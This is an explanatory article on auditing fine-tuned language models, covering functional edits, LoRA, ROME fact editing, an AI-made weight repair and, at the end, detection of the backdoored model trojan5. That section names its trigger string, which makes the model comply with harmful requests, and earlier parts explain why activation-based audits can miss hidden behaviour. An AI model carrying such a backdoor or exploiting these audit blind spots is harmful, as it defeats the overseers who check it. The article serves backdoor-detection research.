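# Functional Edits and Internal Representations in Audits of Fine-Tuned Models

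## Two explanations for a behaviour learned in fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its developers first train it on a very large body of general text. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to give it a skill, a manner or a set of rules. Fine-tuning can also leave a model with behaviour that its users don't know about, either because the developer overlooked a side effect or because somebody added the behaviour on purpose and wants to keep it secret. An auditor tries to find and explain such behaviour in the finished model.

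Suppose a fine-tuned model starts recommending chocolate in its recipes, whether or not it belongs in the dish. One explanation is that the model formed a new internal concept, something like "the people who grade these answers like chocolate", and that this concept now drives what it writes. Another is that the model already had an internal signal for "this is a recipe", and training changed a weight so that this signal now makes the word "chocolate" more likely. Under this second explanation, nothing inside the model represents graders or their tastes.

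The difference matters to auditors because many auditing tools look for concepts. If a model learned the behaviour without a corresponding concept, such a tool can work as designed and still find nothing, the same result it gives for a harmless model.

The literature has no settled name for this contrast. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) draws a similar one between two views of training. In the first, training builds new machinery that displaces the earlier computation. In the second, the base model (the model before fine-tuning) already has the machinery, and training mostly moves representations to places where that machinery already reacts differently. Neither view quite matches the dull explanation of the chocolate behaviour, in which the representation stays where it was and the reaction to it changes. "Functional edit" is a reasonable name for that explanation and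 "represented concept" for its rival, but both terms still need precise definitions.

### Weights, activations and the weight difference

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training stops, and the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular prompt to produce the next token, so they change with the prompt. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer in a stack adds its output to a running vector at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual source for this description. An early layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, but a change to layer 20 cannot affect the stream at layer 10 while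 the model is computing the same token.

Much of the work inside a layer consists of multiplying a vector of activations, *a*, by a matrix of weights, W. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW, the weight difference, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. For one and the same activation,

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa.

For any input, the fine-tuned matrix gives what the base matrix would have given, plus an extra term produced by ΔW, the difference between the two matrices. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from this identity and then examines the singular vectors of ΔW, the directions in which the difference is strongest. The extra term can be zero for many inputs, but ΔW is stored in the model's files even if no input has ever made the term nonzero.

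The identity needs some care when training has changed several layers, as it usually has. The activation arriving at a later layer is then no longer *a* but *a* + δ, and the output becomes

(W + ΔW)(a + δ) = Wa + ΔWa + Wδ + ΔWδ.

ΔWa is a new response to a familiar activation, which is the main part of a functional edit. Wδ is the old response to a change in the activation, and corresponds roughly to the moved representation in Sharma and Trivedi's second view. ΔWδ is a new response to that change. A real fine-tune can contain all three, and the behaviour alone doesn't show their proportions.

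Many fine-tunes, including a good share of those that researchers audit, use a method that keeps ΔW small. This is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory. They freeze the original matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices beside it, so that for an input x the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model before training. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ and ship a single matrix, and anyone with the base weights can recover BA by subtracting W₀.

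In the simplest case, rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row p, so BAx = b(p·x). The number p·x measures how strongly the input matches a pattern, and the adapter adds the fixed direction b in proportion to that match. GPT-3's internal vectors have 12,288 entries, so a full square matrix holds about 151 million weights, while a rank-1 change to it needs 24,576. Hu, Shen and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough on some of their tasks.

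A small ΔW can carry a non-trivial behaviour. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a rank-1 adapter on all layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that recovered 73% to 90% of full fine-tuning's gain on reasoning benchmarks. The adapter has 448 components, each of which produces a single number per token.

### What counts as a represented concept

In machine learning, "representation" often just means "some activations in the middle of the network". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that the word has become too loose to pick out anything useful, and philosophers who work on these systems mostly require more of a representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a model at some activation into an upstream part that produces it and a downstream part that turns it into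 output. For Harding, the activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to do its task, and if the activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding calls the first two criteria Information and Use, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses the same two.

For an auditor's purposes, it is enough to define a represented concept as information that an observer can decode from a model's activations and that the model uses to produce its output. An activation R carries information, in the statistical sense, about a property z if learning R reduces uncertainty about z, or in symbols I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R) > 0, where H measures uncertainty. The use must be causal, so changing only the information should change the output in a way that fits the change.

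Yetman uses a street map of Toronto to show why both conditions are needed. The map carries information about the streets and about the kind of ink the printer had in stock, but a walker uses only the information about the streets. Models also carry plenty of information that their behaviour doesn't depend on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encode linguistic properties their training task didn't require, and findings that a decoder's accuracy need not reflect how much the decoded property matters to behaviour.

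A functional edit is a weight change that alters how a model responds to certain inputs without adding an internal concept that represents the new behaviour. It may depend heavily on existing concepts, as the chocolate habit depends on the concept of a recipe.

These are working definitions, and philosophers would object to parts of both. Harding declines to call the criteria necessary and sufficient. Yetman sets four conditions (the system must also be able to exploit the information, and the information must enable behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances) and claims only that they are sufficient. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reviewed how several fields use the word and concluded that there may be no single definition that everyone, including themselves, could accept.

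The two explanations also differ only in degree, because any edit that changes the output must change some activation when it acts, even if only the final scores from which the model picks its next word. They differ in how early the new signal appears, how many later components depend on it, and whether it follows the supposed concept across different situations or just one narrow cue.

### The chocolate recipe in numbers

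In a toy model, the last activation vector has only four coordinates. The coordinate r is 1 when the prompt is a request for a recipe, e is 1 when the prompt mentions a grader, and n is 1 when it includes a statement that the grader dislikes chocolate. The fourth coordinate, g, stays at 0. The output layer computes a score for the word "chocolate" as a weighted sum of these coordinates. In the base model all four weights are 0, so the score is 0 for every prompt.

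Fine-tuning can produce the habit in two ways. In the reweighted model, training changes only the output weight on r, from 0 to 2. In the concept model, training leaves that weight at 0 but makes an earlier layer compute g = max(0, r + e − 2n), a crude "graders like chocolate" signal, and raises the output weight on g from 0 to 2.

For a plain cake recipe, r is 1 and the other inputs are 0. The reweighted model computes 2 × 1 = 2. The concept model first computes g = 1 and then 2 × 1 = 2. If the scores of all other words stay the same, raising the score of "chocolate" by 2 multiplies its odds by exp(2), about 7.4, in both models. Tests on plain recipes therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

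| Prompt | r, e, n | g in the concept model | Score, reweighted model | Score, concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A letter to a landlord | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What do graders like? | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A cake recipe for a grader who hates chocolate | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows distinguish the two explanations. The concept model mentions chocolate when asked about graders, and leaves it out when the grader is known to hate it. The reweighted model does neither, because it has only a link from "recipe" to "chocolate".

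A detector placed just before the output layer receives r, e, n and g. In the reweighted model, these four numbers are identical to the base model's on every prompt, so no detector in that position can show a change. In the concept model, the cake recipe gives (1, 0, 0, 1), while in the base model it gives (1, 0, 0, 0). In the expansion above, the reweighted model's 2 comes entirely from ΔWa and the concept model's 2 comes entirely from ΔWδ.

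However, an auditor can mistake information that is decodable for information that the model uses. Suppose the auditor trains a detector to predict "a grader would like chocolate here", using the four prompts in the table as examples. The sum r + e − 2n gives the right answer every time, and r, e and n are present in all the models. The detector will therefore succeed on both the reweighted model and the base model, even though the base model has no chocolate habit. The information is decodable, but nothing uses it to choose chocolate. Running the same detector on the base model exposes the mistake.

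The toy example's edit is at the very end of the network. If the edit were at layer 20 of 40 instead, the edited layer would write "chocolate" into the residual stream, and the next twenty layers would carry it. A detector at layer 30 would find it, and deleting it there would stop the habit. "Chocolate comes next" would then count as a represented concept by both conditions, but "graders like chocolate" still would not. The question "does the model represent it?" can therefore be answered only for a specific concept at a specific layer.

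In real models, the same internal answer can lead to different words. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, gave models a few worked examples of a yes-or-no task, with the labels "true" and "false" in one prompt and "cat" and "dog" in another. They copied the activation at the last token from a "true"/"false" run into a "cat"/"dog" run. In the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, copying at layers 18 to 20 made the output switch to the copied answer in the other prompt's vocabulary ("cat" where the source run had "true") at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings. The middle layers had computed the answer, and later layers turned it into the word the prompt required. The prompt set this mapping and no weights changed, so the experiment is only a parallel to the reweighted model, but it makes the toy more plausible.

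### Reading activations and intervening on them

The detector in the toy example is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. Researchers usually keep probes linear on purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of the eye, whose raw signals contain the identity of every object in view, but in a form that takes a lot of processing to extract. A probe powerful enough to do that processing would reveal little about what the next layer can use. However, a linear probe can fail even when the information is present.

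A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of them, a ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, with most of the coefficients f at zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the coefficients. Each direction is called a "feature", and someone then has to work out what it means, typically by looking at the texts that activate it. Both methods are activation readings, as are verbalisers, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words.

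Readings of this kind provide evidence about whether information is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction v to the activations a, or removes it by subtracting (a·v)v when v has length 1, and observes the effect on the output. In the toy example, adding 1 to g while the model writes to the landlord raises the chocolate score to 2 in the concept model and has no effect in the reweighted model.

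Patching copies activations from one run or model into another. Tao and colleagues patched between two prompts, while Sharma and Trivedi patch between two models. They give both models the same input, replace the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the base model's, and run the remaining fine-tuned layers on the result. In the toy example, patching just before the output layer on the cake recipe removes g, so the concept model's score falls from 2 to 0, but the reweighted model still scores 2.

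Hu, Jiang and colleagues warn that when a researcher disables one component of a real network, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A small change in behaviour may therefore understate the component's role. Even a large change shows only that the behaviour depends on the component, not what the component computes.

### Four ways to miss an edit

The identity for ΔW gives a tidy way to work out when an activation reading will miss a functional edit. Either ΔWa is zero on the inputs the auditor tried, or it isn't. If it isn't, the auditor took the reading either before the edit or after it. And if after, the extra term lies either along a direction the model already used or along one that the reading method cannot name. (A term that is merely tiny can also drown in noise, which for practical purposes is the same as zero.)

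If ΔWa is zero on the auditor's data, the trigger (the input condition under which the behaviour appears) was absent from that data. A rank-1 adapter whose pattern p matches only one odd phrase adds nothing to text without that phrase, so the fine-tuned model's activations on that text are the same as the base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that a sparse autoencoder has no feature for the backdoor unless triggered examples make up a sizeable share of its training data. They cite the AxBench benchmark, in which the detection score of sparse autoencoders fell from 0.702 to 0.239, where 1 is perfect, when the share of texts containing a concept fell from half to 1%. Some of that drop probably comes from the metric, because false alarms lower the score more when there are few true cases, but changing the metric would not help if the data contained no true cases.

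An auditor with the right trigger can also miss a change by reading layers upstream of the edit, where activations are the same as before, as in the reweighted model. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning with knowledge editing, which rewrites single facts directly in the weights. Knowledge editing changed activations mainly from the edited layer onwards, while fine-tuning changed them across a wider range of layers. This mistake is therefore more likely with small, local edits than with a normal training run. However, once the model has written "chocolate", that word becomes part of its input and affects activations at every layer, so a probe at layer 3 that responds at that point may only be detecting a word the auditor could have read in the output.

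An edit that reuses an existing direction in a new way is harder to detect, because an auditor reading the model's representations finds only a familiar concept. For example, the "recipe" direction is active while the model writes a recipe, as expected. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning favours reuse. In the LoRA paper, Hu and colleagues took one weight matrix from the 48th layer of GPT-3 and measured how much of it lay along the four strongest directions of the fine-tuning update, ΔW. The result was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the original matrix's own four strongest directions. ΔW itself had a size of 6.91 along its four directions, about 21.5 times the 0.32. They concluded that adaptation amplifies features the model had already learned but did not emphasise. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one matrix, and a direction in a weight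 matrix does not necessarily correspond to a concept.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained single-layer adapters on Gemma 3 12B, for instance to make it always choose the safer of two options, and collected the vectors that each adapter added to the residual stream. For most tasks, an adapter's vectors were nearly parallel, even when half of them came from an unrelated passage on the battle of Trafalgar. These adapters were in effect adding a single direction, although their rank of 64 allowed many. Wang and colleagues' "fuzzy hypothesis" is that the base model already represents the relevant concept, later circuits already use it, and training learns to add a vector in that concept's direction.

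*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) makes a similar argument about trained steering vectors, which matched full fine-tuning on most of its mathematics tests. The argument assumes that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has, so it provides little independent support for the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, an auditor who searches only for new features will often find nothing, and would do better to check which existing features have become stronger or gained new effects.

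The remaining possibility is a change that is present and downstream but unfamiliar, so the reading method has no label for it. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model can describe a fine-tuned model only with features learned from the base model. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on four tasks and compared activations before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, stayed at 0.96 or above. After the same activations passed through an autoencoder from before the fine-tuning, similarities were as low as 0.557. Chopra interprets this as a sign of real changes in the model's representations that the raw activations hide, which may be right. But these autoencoders switch features on and off at thresholds, so a small shift can flip many of them. The labels on the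 flipped features also predate the fine-tuning, so the autoencoder can register a change without having a label for it.

Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with a simpler method of reading directions, the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix to see which words it makes more likely. For the model that had learned to play safe, the top words included "cautious", "lowering", terms for "reduce" in several languages, and "clarinet". For models that had learned a disguised city or an unnamed numerical function, the words made no sense, although the vectors worked. When the researchers retrained steering vectors for the same function from different random starting points, the resulting directions bore little resemblance to one another, so deciphering one would have given an auditor little help with the next.

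## Edits whose mechanism is known: rewritten facts and a hand-made repair

It is hard to judge an auditing method by its results on an ordinary fine-tuned model, because nobody knows in advance which of the two explanations is right. It is easier when someone has deliberately changed the model's weights using a formula, because the editor knows which matrix changed and which inputs trigger its effect.

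The oldest cases come from knowledge editing. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. After a typical ROME edit, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". Ideally, it also answers "Rome" when the prompt is paraphrased, and its answers about other landmarks don't change.

### Rewriting one entry in a layer

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The MLP computes a vector of hidden activations, multiplies it by a matrix W, the down-projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a store of key-value pairs. For "Eiffel Tower", the key k is the vector of hidden activations at the last token, and the value is the product Wk, which later layers can use to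 answer questions about the tower.

An edit needs a new pair. To get the key k\*, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after various snippets of text and averages the hidden activations at its last token. To get the value v\*, it searches by gradient descent for a vector that makes "Rome" the likeliest answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that position. Up to this point no weight has changed. The last step is to find a matrix that maps k\* exactly to v\* while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible. In the least-squares sense this has an exact solution:

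W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Here C describes how the entries of keys vary together in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. The formula has the same form as the rank-1 adapter in the previous section, b(p·k). The vector b = v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value the editor wants and the current one, and the pattern p is C⁻¹k\*, scaled so that p·k\* = 1.

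Suppose keys have three entries, and the three entries of a value stand for Paris, Rome and Beijing. The rows of W are (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0, 0), so its value is (3, 0, 0), for Paris. The editor wants (0, 3, 0), for Rome, so b = (−3, 3, 0). If the entries of keys are uncorrelated and equally large on average, C is the identity matrix and p is (1, 0, 0). The edit then replaces the first column of W, (3, 0, 0), with (0, 3, 0).

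| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after, C = identity | Value after, correlated keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Louvre | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (4.2, 0, 0) | (2.4, 1.8, 0) | (3.6, 0.6, 0) |
| Great Wall | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |

The Great Wall's key is orthogonal to the Eiffel Tower's, so p·k is 0 and its value stays the same. The Louvre's key overlaps with the tower's by 0.6, so the Louvre receives 0.6 of the change and moves part of the way to Rome. The matrix C is there to limit this sort of damage. In the last column of the table, the first two entries of keys have a correlation of 0.5 in ordinary text. The pattern becomes p = (1, −0.5, 0), the Louvre's match falls to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the tower's is still exactly 1. (The correction has a price. A key of (0, 1, 0) is also orthogonal to the tower's,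 but it now receives −0.5 of the change.)

By the definitions in the previous section, this is a functional edit, although a probe at a later layer should detect "the answer is Rome", just as it would detect "chocolate" after the mid-network edit in that section. This is because ROME by default edits layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. But the model already had the concept of Rome, and the procedure adds no representation of "someone has moved this tower".

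### Detecting an edited fact

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested whether activations could still reveal edits made by ROME and three other methods, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. MEMIT, ROME's successor, can write thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. MEND and MALMEN instead train a second network to produce the weight change from the gradient for the new answer, which is the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights. MALMEN also solves a least-squares problem to stop many simultaneous edits from cancelling one another.

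The researchers edited 1,000 facts in each setting, in GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL, and kept the edits that also worked on a paraphrased prompt. They recorded the last layer's activation at the end of each paraphrase and projected it onto the line that best separates edited from unedited facts. The two groups were indistinguishable in the original model. ROME made them separable, and MEMIT did so to a lesser extent. They remained indistinguishable with MEND and MALMEN, and two other projection methods didn't separate them either.

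The paper attributes the separation to the model's high confidence in edited facts. That fits the ROME results, since ROME greatly raised the output probabilities of edited facts. MEND also raised them greatly, but its edited facts did not separate from unedited ones. A likely reason is that MEND raised the probabilities of unedited facts too, so confidence no longer distinguished the two groups. If this is right, the probe on a ROME-edited model detects unusually high confidence, and an auditor could see much of the same thing in the output probabilities without looking inside the model.

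Edits can also be detectable without being linearly separable. The researchers gave an AdaBoost classifier, which combines many simple rules, the last-layer activations and the 1,000 highest output probabilities. It did well enough for them to call it a strong baseline, and it held up when they trained it on one edited model and tested it on another built from the same foundation model. But every test prompt asked about a specific fact, and the classifier only had to decide whether that fact had been edited. An auditor without a list of suspicious facts would first have to guess which ones to ask about.

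These models are small and old by now, and the study did not cover fine-tuning. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared editing with fine-tuning on models up to Llama 3.1 8B. The previous section's finding that edits shift activations mainly from the edited layer onwards comes from an earlier version of this paper. The published version adds that fine-tuning shifts activations more than editing does, and in a more consistent direction. A method that looks for a large common shift should therefore work better on fine-tuned models than on edited ones.

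Cheng and colleagues mainly studied whether edits survive later training, and many don't. They wrote 1,000 facts into Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, a newer method that restricts the change to directions that the model's existing knowledge doesn't use. LoRA training on unrelated commonsense questions then cut the edits' success rate from 93.23% to 50.45%. Surprisingly, training only the unedited layers destroyed more edits than training all the layers.

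ROME's formula may partly explain this, although the experiments did not isolate the mechanism. The edit acts in proportion to p·k. If later training changes the layers before the edit, the key that reaches the edited matrix drifts, p·k falls, and the edit has less effect even though its weights are intact. A weight difference can therefore contain the remains of an edit that no longer affects behaviour. This drift does not explain why training every layer was less destructive.

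### Where the fact is and where the edit works

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit using Causal Tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the subject's token embeddings, the vectors that feed its words into the network, so that the model lost the answer. For the Space Needle, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored activations from a clean run at one position and a few layers, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Layers that restore this probability presumably carry the fact, so they seem the obvious place to change it.

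Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found it was wrong. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing result and the success of a ROME edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

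Part of this is probably a ceiling effect. ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the high scores are still informative, because many of these facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the editing task. In the variant closest to Causal Tracing, the tracing results did correlate with edit success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using those results to choose one.

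This is less surprising given that every layer adds to the same vector, the residual stream. An edit can write "Rome" strongly enough to outweigh whatever the other layers contribute about Paris. An auditor who finds a changed matrix in layer 6 therefore learns where somebody intervened, but little about where the base model kept the fact.

### A repair written by another model

ROME changes one fact. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) describes a much broader change of behaviour whose mechanism is equally well documented. Weight-space programming is their term for a general-purpose language model reading or writing another network's weights by reasoning about them, without training that network. In the best-known experiment, they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, better at mathematics. Astra had a Python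 session with the weights loaded and could run the small model on up to 50 batches of text.

Qwen3.5-0.8B gets stuck repeating the same few lines of reasoning, a fault its documentation mentions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra's prompt listed repetition as something it might repair.

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) uses the published logs to explain the repair. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a piece of productive reasoning with a looping version of it. It ran them through the small model, averaged the residual-stream vectors for each kind of text, and subtracted the productive average from the looping average. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction u in which the stream moves when the model loops.

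The edit itself concerns the same kind of matrix as in ROME. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of the columns of W, with the hidden activations h as the weights. A column w that points partly along u pushes the model towards looping whenever its activation is positive. Astra replaced such columns by

w − α(u·w)u.

If u·w is 0.5, then α = 1 brings it to 0 and the column stops contributing to the loop. With α = 6 it becomes 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so the column pushes against looping five times as hard as it originally pushed towards it.

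The original model scored about 9% on practice problems. Treating every column in layers 15 and 19 raised the score to 33% with α = 1 and 48% with α = 3. Replacing u with a random direction gave 12.5%, so the gain depended on the direction. Astra chose α = 6 and treated only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most along u in looping text. This version scored 55% and covers 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

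On the held-out tests, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The share of MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra had worked only on mathematics. Loops spoil answers of every kind, so stopping them should help well beyond mathematics.

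The weight difference in each layer is ΔW = uvᵀ, where v is −α(u·w) for each edited column and zero for all the others. At each token the edit adds (v·h)u to the residual stream, which again has the form b(p·x). ROME fits its pattern to one subject, while v responds to a few hidden activations that are active when the model loops. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, point out that this is a special case of steering, a push along a fixed direction whose strength depends linearly on the current activations. They don't think it counts as native weight editing, because Astra followed a recipe that steering researchers already use. The equivalence helps explain the mechanism. The unedited model already had the direction and the columns that wrote along it, and Astra changed the sign and size of those columns' contribution.

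### What the 40 points consist of

Takehi and colleagues describe the edit as removing an obstacle. They do not claim that the small model learned any mathematics, though the two scores alone might suggest it. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits them with a fair control. Astra could raise the score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, only from 6.8% to 7.7%. But Maier also objects that they did not try simpler ways of stopping the loops, such as changing the decoding settings, which govern how a model's output is sampled and when it stops.

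Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) made that comparison in *Steering Out of the Loop*. In their re-run, the edit raised the MATH-500 score from 7.6% to 51.7%. They then left the weights unchanged and switched off the model's thinking mode, the long preliminary reasoning in which it gets stuck. This raised the score to 48.6%, recovering 93% of the edit's 44.1-point gain. The same switch recovered 82% of the gain on GSM8K and 56% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broader exam. Raising only the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from the original test's 0.6 to the recommended 1.0 gave 17.6%.

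Yang and colleagues also looked for problems that only the edited model could solve. On 426 of the MATH-500 problems, the original model looped in all four attempts. They gave it 32 more attempts at each, spread over eight changes to decoding. Of the edited model's 747 correct answers on these problems, 97.7% were to problems the original model had solved at least once in those extra attempts. The few others are weak evidence of new ability, because in a fresh set of samples the original model solved about as many of the remaining problems as the edited model did (a difference of one problem, with an interval from −9 to 11).

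If unfinished answers count as wrong, the edited model's accuracy on a single attempt is still higher than under the best decoding change, by 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.3 on GSM8K. However, a majority vote over several attempts with thinking off does at least as well on both tests without using more tokens. Most of the gain therefore comes from ability the model already had, which the weight change made easier to reach.

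Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, also objects to the word "read", because Astra inspected raw numbers only in the experiments on tiny networks. For Qwen, it wrote programs and ran the model repeatedly. The distinction has some practical importance, since Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, found that the ability to run calculations mattered in audits of small clinical networks and access to the weights did not.

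The repair replicates well. Barry's re-run scored 50.9% on MATH-500, close to the 51.7% that Yang and colleagues measured. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), which tries the technique on a vision-language model, cites replications in which other frontier models produced the same fix for the loops. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) is a replication with Anthropic's Claude, and its title describes the wider pattern, in which very different weight changes can stop the loops.

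Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints. It looks for the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and barely affects productive tokens. With Astra's direction, the resulting edit changed 16,291 weights, compared with Astra's 130,188, and the edited model scored 51.7% on MATH-500. (Astra's count is slightly below 131,072 because rounding left some stored values unchanged.) *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that tiny edits found by gradient training also stop the loops. These edits complement Astra's.

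*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 new searches with Astra. In six of them, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement. Three of the 16 searches were for mathematics on the same small model, and all three ended with edits in layer 23. One edit changed 1,023 values in a single column and gained 29.45 points on MATH-500. Another changed about a thousand times as many values and gained 5.00 points, and the last changed nearly two million and gained 27.30. An auditor therefore can't judge what an edit does from the number of weights it changes. A good test score isn't enough to rule out other effects either, since *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) found that a repair with a good score can also carry a second, unrequested behaviour.

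### No new concept, but sometimes a trace

The repaired Qwen model doesn't seem to have gained a new concept, such as "stop repeating yourself". The loop direction u already existed before the edit, since Astra computed it from the unedited model. After the edit, the same hidden activations in layers 15 and 19 produce a different push along u. A large change in behavior, here from running on to the token limit to finishing a proof, evidently doesn't require a new concept.

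Such edits can still be detected. On text where the unedited model would start to loop, a detector for u placed just after layer 15 should give different readings for the two models. The ROME results show that readings also differ for rewritten facts, provided the prompt mentions the edited subject. In both cases the detector responds to something the model already computed, such as confidence or the tendency to loop. To recognise the reading as odd, the auditor needs either a comparison with the base model or examples of known edits.

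On prompts that don't trigger the edit, there may be very little trace of it in the model's internal representations. Real keys are seldom perfectly orthogonal, so an edit will usually change the representations of unrelated prompts slightly, perhaps too little to notice. The weight difference, however, contains the edit regardless of the prompt.

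## A poisoned model whose backdoor showed in its weights

Poisoned training data leaves no record of what it changed in the model, unlike an edit made with a formula. The difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning includes both the backdoor and everything else the model learned, and the auditor doesn't know the trigger.

The model trojan5 is a good test of what an auditor can do in this position. Javier Rando and colleagues released it in 2024, with four others, for a competition in finding backdoors. All five started as Llama 2 7B and learned to refuse harmful requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that human raters would prefer. The organisers poisoned the feedback so that trojan5 refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the string "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

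Zhong and Raghunathan used trojan5 to compare ways of finding the trigger's effect in a model's activations. They took 313 harmful requests and a set of similarly structured harmless requests, and added the trigger to some or all of the harmful ones. They then recorded the activations just before the model wrote the first token of its answer.

### Ten triggered prompts among hundreds

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. It needs no labels, so an auditor could run it on any traffic. The leading components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when Zhong and Raghunathan included triggered versions of all 313 harmful prompts, but not when they included only 10.

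With only ten triggered prompts, PCA no longer finds the direction that sets them apart, because they add too little variance. Those ten prompts produce the same activations in both analyses. If a fraction f of the prompts contain the trigger, and the trigger shifts the activation by a distance d, the shift adds f(1 − f)d² to the variance. With 313 triggered prompts and 626 clean ones (assuming one harmless request for each harmful one), f is 1/3 and the shift adds 0.222d². With 10 triggered prompts it adds 0.015d², about a fourteenth as much. Harmful and harmless requests then each make up about half of the data, so the factor for the difference between them is about 0.25. To add as much variance, the trigger would have to shift activations about four times as far as harmfulness does.

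Another approach is to guess the direction. Following earlier work at Anthropic on backdoored models, Zhong and Raghunathan built probes from pairs of contrasting instructions. One pair contrasted a request for "cheerful inspiring words" with a request for "bad terrible ugly curse words", and the other contrasted a request for something the model usually says with a request for something it usually doesn't. Subtracting the activation for one instruction from the activation for the other gives a direction without any labelled backdoor data. These probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but could not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, which is understandable because the trigger doesn't change how harmful a request is.

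The model's output was no better for detecting the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the probabilities the model gave to the first word of its answer. It tended to begin with "Sure" for harmless prompts and for harmful prompts with the trigger, and with "Sorry" for harmful prompts without the trigger. Triggered harmful prompts therefore looked more like harmless prompts than untriggered harmful ones did, and an auditor looking for unusual first words would have singled out the refusals.

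### Directions from the weight difference

The method that worked, WeightWatch, takes its directions from ΔW. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

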